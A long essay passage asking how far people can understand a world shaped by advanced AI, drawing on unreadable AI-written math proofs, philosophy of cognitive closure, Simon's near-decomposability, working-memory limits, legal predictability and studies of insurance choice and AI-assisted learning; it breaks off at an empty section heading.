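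A community can also stop understanding a subject while the papers on it remain available. Early in his career, Thurston proved several striking theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, people were advising students to keep out of the field because they thought he was solving all its open problems. He thought interesting questions remained, and he attributed the decline in interest to papers that were too hard for outsiders to follow and to his having left other people little to discover. Writing in the early 1990s, he thought that few living mathematicians understood the subject nearly as well as it had been understood then. The theorems were still true and published, so mathematicians had lost comprehension of the subject even though it was as transparent as before.

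### Proof without understanding

A mathematical proof can establish that something is true without showing anyone why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. He compared this to a novice printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that he didn't really want the printout.

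Thurston had a stake in this debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. They have a point, because outsiders can't easily check an understanding that a few people share in conversation. Only a handful of people can verify or understand Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the *abc* conjecture, according to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023), and he wrote it without the help of a superhuman machine.

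On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. An unreleased model produced most of the manuscripts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Another contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person who did this would get a Fields Medal at once, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Mathematicians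 have not yet confirmed either proof.

Many of the manuscripts come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have been formalised. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but a person must still make sure that these express the problem mathematicians had in mind. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* likewise says that independent mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of what Lean has checked.

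Other results were checked less. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the papers without full verification. Within a day of the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error in an argument the other two relied on, and it corrected 14 others.

If the result about the zeta function holds up, a number theorist could use it to bound how far the count of primes strays from the standard estimate, even if she had never followed the proof. She would be relying on a true statement, as the fisherman relies on his table. She could even use Lean to answer some what-if questions. If she deletes one of the theorem's assumptions and Lean still accepts the proof, the proof never needed it. If Lean rejects the proof, she learns only that this argument fails without the assumption.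 The theorem might still be true for another reason, and to find out, she would need to understand the assumption's role.

So far the human readers have struggled. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware reports that some researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, and that checking everything could take years. It also reports that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them.

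None of this shows that the proofs are beyond human understanding. People also write unreadable papers, and a bad exposition can hide an ordinary idea. Scientific American reports that experts who went through a nearly 250-page paper on earlier results by OpenAI's model Astra found that two of the most exciting results drew on ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. Readers who can recognise where an idea came from have begun to understand the proof. OpenAI has also promised workshops and clearer explanations. A proof that experts still couldn't understand after years of serious effort would be much better evidence for step 2, but these proofs were released only days ago.

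The risk to the community is more immediate. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told Business Insider that the release had upended the work of many early-career mathematicians, and suggested that it had wiped out whole research programmes. Thurston saw something similar in foliations, where the papers were hard and little was left for a newcomer to prove. If students go elsewhere, there may be nobody to digest the results. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

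### Could some truths be closed to us for good?

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that we are closed to it. Introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and we can't perceive consciousness by observing the brain. He adds that reasoning from what we perceive only introduces concepts of the same general kind as those we started with.

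The argument depends on that last assumption, which looks doubtful. Physicists began with what they could see and feel and arrived at curved spacetime, which resembles nothing they had seen or felt. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that people can't understand the consequences of their choices. Patients, for example, consent to anaesthetics without a theory of how brains produce experience.

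Noam Chomsky makes a more general argument from biology that the inborn structure that lets a creature learn some things quickly also puts other things out of its reach. He has often used the example of a rat that can learn complicated mazes but never one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered fork. People are organisms too, so he expects some questions to be beyond their understanding. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he distinguished problems, which lie within our abilities, from mysteries, which don't.

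It would be strange if evolution had given us minds without limits, but the prime-number maze is a less helpful example than it looks. People solve the maze by counting, which they learned from other people, rather than by instinct. So Chomsky has to assume that the limits of our inborn abilities also limit whatever we build on them.

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he took a different conceptual scheme to be a language that is largely true but can't be translated into ours. To make sense of this, we'd need a notion of truth that didn't depend on translation, and he thought we had none. Under our best theory of truth, we state what makes a foreign sentence true in our own words, which requires translating it. And if we couldn't translate anything some creatures uttered, we'd have no good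 reason to think they were speaking.

Thomas Nagel answered Donald Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. These people could never understand general relativity, but one of them might wonder whether there were truths that none of them could grasp, and there would be. Davidson's reasoning would lead them to dismiss the question. Nagel's reply seems to me decisive against the claim that the idea of truths beyond human understanding is nonsense, though it leaves open whether we are in a similar position. Davidson's argument is also about understanding speakers, whereas an implant or a tax system can baffle people without expressing any thoughts for them to translate.

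In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. He thinks people crossed a similar threshold, so a cleverer being could surpass them only in speed and memory, and they can use machines to add to both. On his view, Vinge's dog is a bad model for us because dogs never crossed that threshold.

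But running a program isn't the same as understanding it. A clerk who worked through a chatbot's calculation by hand could explain its answer no better than its makers can. Deutsch could reply that people explain things by inventing conjectures and criticising them, which the clerk doesn't do. But then he would have to show that human creativity is universal, and the theorems about computers don't establish that.

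Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry defend a more modest view in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), distinguishing being able to represent something correctly from finding it intuitive. Nobody can picture a particle in a superposition of states, but physicists can calculate what it would do in a different apparatus, so by the what-if test they comprehend it to a considerable degree. Vlerick and Boudry object that arguments for closure are based on the brain alone, although people think with notation, instruments, metaphors and one another.

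This is the best reply to Chomsky, and researchers have had some success teaching people concepts found in machines. But the reply assumes that the person still does some of the understanding. A physicist with an equation can say which changes would matter and roughly why. If she merely submits each what-if question to a machine and reads out the answer, the machine has replaced the understanding she was supposed to contribute.

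### Accurate explanations that are too long to follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can explain some decisions of an advanced AI in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. A complete account of such a decision would be the model itself, which is too big for anyone to follow, and any account short enough to follow leaves something out. This pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on humans lacking the necessary concepts.

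Taken strictly, Yampolskiy's standard would mean that nobody understands even a simple device such as a kettle. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, observes that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that only a being who knew every variable and condition in a system could understand it completely. A shorter explanation meets people's needs if it lets them correctly answer the what-if questions they care about.

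But suppose a simple rule agrees with a model in 99% of a million decisions. The rule is an excellent summary for most purposes, yet it is wrong about 10,000 cases, and a person who relies on it can't tell whether hers is one of them. If those cases are also the dangerous ones, the summary leaves out what she needed to know.

### When there isn't enough time

Limits of time and memory can produce the same result even when no concept is missing. Imagine a panel with 20 switches and one lamp, whose colour depends on the whole combination of switches. Someone who tried one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years to try all 1,048,576. With 40 switches, she would need about two million years. A child could understand any one fact about the larger panel, but nobody will ever know them all. If each switch instead added its own fixed amount of light, she could work out the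 40-switch panel in under an hour.

Working together helps when people can divide up what there is to learn. If an average manuscript from the October release took one expert a month to digest, all 722 would take one expert about 60 years, or 60 experts about a year. If OpenAI released that many every month, keeping up would take 722 experts working full time, and they'd still have to explain the results to one another. The experts' ability to understand any particular proof would be the same in both cases.

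People who run out of time to understand something don't always realise it. According to *The Flatland Fallacy*, the limits of human cognition are one reason psychologists settle for explanations that are too simple, and a simple explanation can feel like real understanding. The citizens of an overloaded city might feel sure they know why its housing plan works, and vote on that basis.

These practical limits are enough to support a version of step 2 in which "could not" means "could not in time". The woman with failing kidneys has to decide within weeks, so an explanation that would take her a century to follow is no use to her. The stronger version requires cognitive closure, and none of the arguments for closure shows that it applies to the options people have to choose between.

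## What a world must be like for people to comprehend it

A person could learn a panel of 40 independent switches in under an hour, but could never learn one on which all 40 interacted. Her mind is the same in both cases, so how much people can comprehend depends partly on how their surroundings are arranged. Whoever designs those surroundings, even a machine far cleverer than people, can therefore influence whether step 2 of the argument comes true.

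### Parts that people can learn separately

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Walls with good but imperfect insulation separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, it is nearly even within each room, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

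Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, so someone forecasting the temperature of one room needs the average temperature of the room next door but can ignore its individual cubicles. Let *rᵢⱼ* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. This rate is large within a room, at most a small number *ε* between rooms, and zero where two cubicles share no wall. The smaller *ε* is, the longer an observer can treat the rooms as separate.

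Dividing a system into largely independent parts greatly reduces how much there is to learn. The panel of 20 interacting switches has 1,048,576 settings, which take about two years to learn at one a minute. If the switches instead form four independent blocks of five, each with its own lamp, each block has 2⁵ = 32 settings. The whole panel then has 4 × 32 = 128 settings to learn, which takes two hours and eight minutes. The blocks needn't be perfectly independent. If each lamp also depends on whether most of the switches in the other blocks are on, each setting has two versions, making 256 to learn.

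Separate parts help only if people can see their separate effects. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he would need about 500. Our panel's four blocks would be just as independent if it had a single lamp that lit only when all of them were set correctly. But anyone looking for the right setting would again face a million combinations.

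Simon argues that so many natural systems are made of parts because evolution produces complex forms much faster when there are stable intermediate ones. He compares this to two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches with about 1,000 pieces. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses little when the phone rings. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a piece, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

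That argument doesn't apply to a designer whom nobody interrupts. When no phone calls interrupt them, Tempus needs 1,000 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies. A machine that designed an implant or a tax system in one go might have no reason to give it parts that people could learn separately. It might do so anyway to make repairs easier, but people couldn't count on that.

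Simon warns that important systems that are complex without being hierarchical may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He leaves open how far the world is comprehensible because it is built in layers, and how far it only looks layered because people overlook the parts that aren't. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other prices and some economy-wide totals, but he notes that consumer spending is a partial exception, with strong links to most other parts of the economy. The tax question the woman is voting on in her city therefore doesn't divide neatly into separate parts, since households that pay more tax may spend less in almost every trade. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, recalls that the notion of hierarchy "came under pressure" when researchers began to apply complexity theory to social systems.

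### About four variables at a time

Someone could memorise all 32 settings of one block without seeing how its five switches work together. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured how many interacting variables people can handle at once. They showed participants bar graphs of invented data and asked them to complete a description. A simple description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable could change how much stronger it is, and a fourth could change the size of that effect. Participants had to consider all the variables together, which limited how far they could break the problem into easier ones.

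The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics tried to solve puzzles with different numbers of variables. They became slower and less accurate between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. With four, they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Most other people would probably not do better than the academics. Halford concluded that people couldn't understand a five-dimensional world, but mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by writing equations. The experiment shows how much people can keep in their heads at once on one kind of puzzle.

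Other research gives similar numbers. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of working memory's central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways around the limit. People can split a task into steps and do them one at a time, or treat several variables as one, as a speedometer combines distance and time. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures* adds that each of the four or so units people hold in mind can contain four more, which gives 16 items on two levels and, if the pattern continues, 64 on three. But people can safely treat a department or a block of switches as one thing only if its inner details barely affect anything outside it. So both methods work best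 in a nearly decomposable world.

When neither method works, people may simplify the problem without noticing what they have left out. Halford warned that someone coordinating firefighters might fall back on a version of the task that ignores some of the circumstances, and so make the wrong decision.

Designers can take the limit into account. *An alternative to the black box* describes decision rules for scheduling jobs that use at most four variables, most of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the current job is late. But a procedure that is easy to follow can still be hard to understand. Someone who correctly fills in a 200-question tax form, one question at a time, may have no idea how her tax would change if she married, because that could depend on many of her answers at once.

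### Rules that outlast the time it takes to learn them

Suppose it takes a time *L* to learn a set of rules, and the rules change without warning every *T*. If *T* is shorter than *L*, nobody ever knows all of them. If *T* is longer, a person who starts learning at once knows them all for a fraction 1 − *L*/*T* of the time. The panel with four blocks takes 128 minutes to learn. If its wiring changes every 24 hours, she knows the whole panel 91% of the time. If it changes every two hours, she never does. The panel with 20 interacting switches is no use to her unless its wiring lasts more than two years.

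Dividing the panel into blocks also limits the damage from change. If only one block changes each day, she has 32 settings to relearn and can keep using the other three blocks in the meantime.

Rules also have to last as long as the plans people base on them. A worker may learn a pension scheme's rules in a weekend, but if she saves for 40 years, she needs them to hold for about that long, or at least to change in ways that protect what she has already paid in.

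Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, sees a similar problem in government by AI. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he imagines an AI that keeps rebalancing collective decisions based on everything it knows about people's preferences. Each adjustment might be an improvement, but people would find it hard to follow what was going on. He suggests that the AI could give some weight to consistency over time.

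Change is harmless if it follows a pattern that people know. The tide moves all day, and a traffic light changes every minute or so, but people plan by both. Tax bands that rise with inflation are a little harder to predict, though anyone can look up how officials adjust them. So the rule that governs the changes has to last. The levers that a machine reshuffled after every pull had no such rule.

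### Rules that people can find and read

Anyone can investigate gravity by dropping things. A society's rules are harder to discover by experiment, since a person who breaks one to see what happens may go to prison. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding every case afresh, so that there are no rules to learn. He then writes a code and keeps it secret, and his later attempts go wrong for other reasons. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures:

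1. Officials decide by general rules.
2. They publish those rules.
3. The rules apply to future conduct and not to the past.
4. People can understand them.
5. They don't contradict one another.
6. They don't demand the impossible.
7. They don't change so often that people can't guide their actions by them.
8. Officials act as the published rules say they will.

In the end Rex has a clear, consistent and public code, but his judgments have nothing to do with it. A subject who had memorized the code might do worse than one who had never read it, like the woman who trusted false labels. Fuller thought that a country that completely fails to meet any one of the requirements has no legal system. Short of that, he saw most of them as ideals that a country can partly meet, and he thought publication was the easiest to turn into a strict duty.

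The economist Friedrich Hayek had already explained in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that such rules help people plan their own affairs. If a government announces in advance how it will use its powers, people can foresee with fair certainty what it will do. He compared this to putting up signposts rather than ordering people which road to take. Whoever puts up a signpost doesn't need to know where travellers are going, and travellers can use it for journeys that nobody in the government thought of.

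Hayek argued that for some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, it matters more that everyone follows the same rule than which rule it is. Wolfram points out that cars with enough computing power could manage without this rule, because each could calculate a path that weaves between the others. A pedestrian on such a road wouldn't know which way to look. Wolfram adds that if people are to stay involved, the world presumably has to be predictable enough for them to operate in it.

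### Gravity, gods and the law

The usual justification for courts following precedent is that people can make contracts and choose what to do only if they can foresee the legal consequences. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky writes that the law exists "to provide a predictable environment in which people can optimize their own futures". Before he learned this justification, he thought courts followed precedent out of respect for the past. That seemed backwards to him, since later judges should know more than earlier ones and nobody would want engineers to treat old designs as binding.

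Yudkowsky applies the same idea to help from a far more intelligent AI. If the AI granted favours one by one, people would pray to it, and they would learn little from success or failure because the next answer might depend on what the AI thought of them that day. Gravity works the same way every time, so people can study it and build better wings. The improved rules he proposes would be "stable and understandable enough that people can manipulate them" and shape their futures together, and the AI would otherwise leave them alone. He can't think of a form of help that would do people less harm, though he admits there may be one.

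One reader made a similar point about unemployment benefit. They would rather have a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide in each case how much money would be good for the claimant.

Surroundings can also be predictable without fixed rules. One reader in the same discussion pointed out that a judge's reasoning is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, yet people find judges easier to predict because they can run through similar reasoning themselves. This method stops working when the judge is much cleverer than they are. Another reader worried that the improved rules might be so complicated that people would in effect live under an alien mind, even if it was friendly. This reader thought it might be better for the AI to seem like a person, since people are good at reasoning about people.

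The answer to this worry was that people need to comprehend the rules but not the process that produced them. An AI that understood people well could make keeping the rules comprehensible one of its aims. This answer seems right for people who only want to live by the rules. A driver can plan her journey around a timetable without knowing why the planners chose it. But if she wants to change the timetable, she needs to know what would happen under a different one, and the planners' reasons start to matter.

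Yudkowsky gives modern legal systems "a low Fail" because they have so many regulations. A commenter in the discussion proposes a constitutional test under which one person must be able to read the entire law in a month, with eight hours of sleep a night. This test would still allow a long code, since someone reading 250 words a minute for 14 hours a day could read 6.3 million words in 30 days. Understanding the law would also be harder than reading it, because a code with only 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs of rules that might affect each other. A short code full of cross-references could be harder to live by than a long one with self-contained chapters.

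Brevity can also make rules ambiguous. One reader proposed a tax code about a page long, listing income bands and their rates. Another pointed out that it could be read to mean that someone earning $40,000 would pay $2,000 more tax than someone earning a dollar less, because the 25% rate would replace the 20% rate on her whole income. Tax bands don't normally work like that, but the proposal didn't rule it out. Other readers asked how the code would define income and whether it would tax companies. One of them noted that if the statute doesn't settle such questions, courts and regulators have to, so the complexity remains but is harder to see.

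A long, precise legal code can be comprehensible if each person can find the parts that apply to her and be confident that the others don't. Another reader concluded that a law can't be both unambiguous and understandable to ordinary people. That may be true of the law as a whole, but nobody needs to understand all of it. Most taxpayers, for example, never receive a boat as a gift and can ignore the rule about whether it counts as income.

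### Simple rules with unforeseeable results

A society's rules, like those of chess, can be short, fixed and public and can still have consequences that nobody can foresee. Wolfram studied this in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour if the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise.

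Rule 30 is a simple procedure for recolouring a row of cells step by step. If the row starts endlessly white except for one black cell, the colours of that middle cell at successive steps are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black, white, white, white. The sequence goes on looking random, and in 2019 Wolfram offered prize money for settling several questions about it, including whether there is a real shortcut to finding the colour at a given step. He calls a system computationally irreducible if finding out what it does requires, in effect, carrying out the whole process. *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that AI wouldn't provide a general way around this, because its computations are at most equivalent in sophistication to the system's. Wolfram bases this argument on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

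If he is right, people who drafted a constitution for AIs could understand every clause and still not foresee all its consequences. Even if the AIs passed every test the drafters could devise, the drafters couldn't be sure how the AIs would behave in an earthquake unlike any before it.

Irreducible systems still have some predictable features, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. His example is that the leftmost cell of the pattern is always black. In Rule 30, this is because a white cell turns black when its left neighbour is white and its right neighbour is black, as is always the case just beyond the pattern's left edge. Wolfram believes every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets, but nothing guarantees that they include the features people care about. If a tenant's rent depended on the middle cell, knowing the colour of the edge would not help them predict it.

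She could, however, run the rule herself. Irreducibility means she can't skip steps, but she can compute them faster than the city carries them out. To reach step 1,000 from a single black cell, she would have to work out the colours of about a million cells, which a laptop can do easily. If the city took one step a month, she could know her rent 83 years in advance. Prediction becomes hopeless when the system runs as fast as any computer available to her, or when she can't measure its starting state exactly. Both could be true of a network of AIs that responds to events all over the world.

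Wolfram compares living among such AIs to living with the weather. People can't forecast every storm, but they can build roofs so that most storms don't matter much. He adds that people have had a very long time to adapt to nature, but AIs are new. Much of the predictability in an AI world might therefore have to come from how people arrange their lives around the machines.

### Simple surfaces and rigid rules

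Designers can also make a complicated system look simple by hiding what matters. A speedometer shows a driver how fast she is going, but as *Planning Following Stroke* points out, a single reading doesn't reveal how speed depends on distance and time. To work out how much sooner she would arrive at 60 kilometres an hour than at 50, she also needs the distance. Over 100 kilometres, she would save 20 minutes.

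In Simon's building, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building once the temperatures of the cubicles within each room have evened out. If someone then lights a stove in one cubicle, the room's thermometer may at first show nothing unusual. Summaries like this work well in ordinary conditions but can fail just when a person most needs to know what is happening. The city's voters would have the same problem if they knew only the average rent under each housing plan.

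Comprehensible rules can also be unjust. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's requirements are compatible with very great injustice. A government could publish clear and lasting rules that bar some of its people from owning land. Those people could predict exactly how officials would treat them, but might have very few options worth choosing between.

A reader of *Free to Optimize* complained that courts that follow precedent would rather repeat their mistakes than correct them inconsistently. Another defended precedent because judges have a reason to look for a good rule, even if it goes against a party they sympathise with, when they know their decision will bind later courts. Wolfram notes that human legal systems can add patches when new cases turn up, whereas AIs that simply followed their constitution could not tell that a bad result was a mistake. People therefore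 need some way to amend the rules, and announcing amendments in advance would keep the rules mostly predictable.

Making a world comprehensible can also make it less efficient. When everyone is driving into town in the morning, half the road may be almost empty, and Wolfram's weaving cars would make better use of it. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to use systems that aren't irreducible, which means giving up the full power of computation. So a designer who wanted people to comprehend their world would sometimes have to choose a worse implant or a slower road.

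### The requirements and their thresholds

| What the world needs | Is it a matter of degree? |
|---|---|
| Parts that people can learn separately, with visible effects | Yes. The weaker the links between parts, the less people miss by ignoring them |
| Few variables that people must consider together | Yes, but the difficulty rises steeply at about four |
| Rules that outlast the time needed to learn and use them | Partly. Below that time nobody can know all the rules, and above it longer is better |
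| Public rules | Hardly. People can either find a given rule or not |
| Clear rules | Yes, and extra precision can make them longer |
| Officials and machines that follow the published rules | Yes, though frequent exceptions can make knowledge of the rules worse than useless |
| Predictability in the things people care about | Yes, and the amount needed depends on the choice and the chooser |

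## What complexity already does to people's choices

A patient with an American health plan often has to combine four numbers to work out what she will pay. She pays her first bills of the year herself, up to an amount called the deductible. After that she pays a fixed fee for some services (a copayment) and a percentage of the price of others (coinsurance), until her payments reach a yearly maximum. People wrote these rules and can explain them, but nobody can explain the kidney patient's implant. Because somebody can work out which plan is best, researchers can check whether people who don't understand their options choose worse.

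### Health plans that their owners misread

*Consumers' Misunderstanding of Health Insurance* (Loewenstein, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 202 Americans aged 25 to 64 who had insurance through an employer and made or shared their household's health decisions. More than 90% said they knew what a deductible, a copayment and a yearly maximum were, and 57% said they knew what coinsurance was. On multiple-choice questions, 78% picked the right definition of a deductible and 34% the right definition of coinsurance. Only 14% got all four terms right.

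The participants then looked at a typical plan and answered questions about it. Over three quarters knew what they would pay to see a doctor in the plan's network, but only 11% could work out their share of a $100,000 hospital stay. People who saw a doctor at least once a month did no better than the rest, although a survey this small could miss a modest difference.

Someone who fails a quiz might still pick a good plan for crude reasons. *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2015) examines real choices at a large firm where most of the available plans were bad for everyone. The version published in 2017 covers 23,894 employees, whose plans differed only in price and in how much of each bill the employee paid.

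One health plan can be worse than another for every buyer. Suppose a buyer pays the premium plus her bills up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest. Lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $750 saves her at most $250 a year. If the lower deductible adds $400 to her annual premium, she loses $400 in a year without bills and $150 in a year with bills of $1,000 or more. Economists say that the high-deductible plan dominates the other, because she would do better with it however ill she expects to be and however much she dislikes risk.

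Most employees still chose dominated plans, which cost them the equivalent of 24% of their premiums, according to the 2017 version. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose these plans, and most people who had chosen badly didn't switch to a better plan the next year. Follow-up experiments suggested that preferences such as a strong dislike of surprise bills explained little of this. Bhargava and colleagues attributed the choices to poor knowledge of insurance and naive ideas about price and health risk.

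Menus like this firm's are common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms they studied, and that choosing it typically saves more than $500 a year. They think such menus may arise without anyone intending to mislead employees, because employers pass on to their staff the large difference in average cost between the two kinds of plan.

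### Contracts people skip and auctions they misplay

The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service would have taken a typical adult at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent under a minute on them on average. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. By the study's count, 98% missed this.

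It is not clear that the students chose badly, even though the terms were fully disclosed to them. No court would enforce the clause, and anyone who read every contract she was given would have little time for anything else. The students may also have trusted the site because their university seemed to be testing it. However, the same terms allowed the company to share users' data with employers and intelligence agencies. A real company might do that, and a student might care, but the company could not tell from her click on "agree" whether she did.

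Insurance menus and contracts differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of people's trouble with them comes from complexity. The economist Shengwu Li avoided this problem in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) by comparing pairs of procedures that have the same best strategy and lead to the same result when everyone follows it.

One of his pairs consists of two auctions. In the first, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who thinks the prize is worth $60 should bid $60. If she bids $70 and the next bid is $65, she wins but overpays by $5. If she bids $50 and the highest rival bid is $55, she misses a gain of $5. Many people don't see that bidding $60 is best. In the second auction, the price rises on a clock until only one bidder is left, and she should stay in until it reaches $60. She hardly needs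 to think about her rivals. If she leaves earlier, she gets nothing. Staying in until $60 can't lose her money, but winning above $60 would.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where a person might depart from it, the best she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by sticking to it. The clock auction has such a strategy and the sealed auction doesn't, and people played the clock auction much better in his laboratory experiments. He also compared two ways of sharing out prizes among four people in order of priority. When the participants submitted ranked lists, about 36% of the games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had ranked the prizes honestly. When they took turns picking, about 7% did.

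This is the cleanest evidence in the group that difficulty itself leads people to choose worse. It also shows that people needed to understand very little to choose well, since they could pick the best remaining prize without knowing any auction theory. But Li also proved that some useful procedures can't be rearranged to make the best strategy obvious.

### Learning less with an AI assistant

People can also miss out on understanding they would otherwise have gained. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never worked with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

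The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The Decoder, a technology news site, estimates from the paper's chart that the averages were around 50% with the assistant and 65% without. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes that the quiz covered concepts the programmers had used only minutes before. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

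The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those questions are close to the what-if test for comprehension, because finding a fault requires knowing how the program would behave if a line were different. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, while those with it ran into a median of one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without it learned more because they solved those errors themselves.

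They also watched screen recordings of the people who had the assistant, and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
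| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These results don't establish that an assistant does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things. The programmers chose how to work, so those who wanted to understand Trio might have learned more with any tool, and the groups are tiny. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, so effort alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve learning.

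The trial lasted about an hour, nobody's job depended on knowing Trio, and the chat assistant it tested is old by 2026 standards. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write whole programs on their own to leave people with even less understanding, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot despite firmer warnings. They were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to hurry, but many people have similar reasons to hurry at work.

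Results from other trials differ in the size of the effect and even its direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without the assistant, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Another, with 117 people, found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what their writers learned. Across a set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved the work at hand but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

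In both the positive trial and the large negative set, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts or give hints did better than people who had it produce the text or the solution. The researchers assigned access to the assistant at random but only observed how people used it, a limitation the review notes in such comparisons. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that told some people to ask for explanations and others to ask for answers, and made sure they did.

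### Letting an assistant decide

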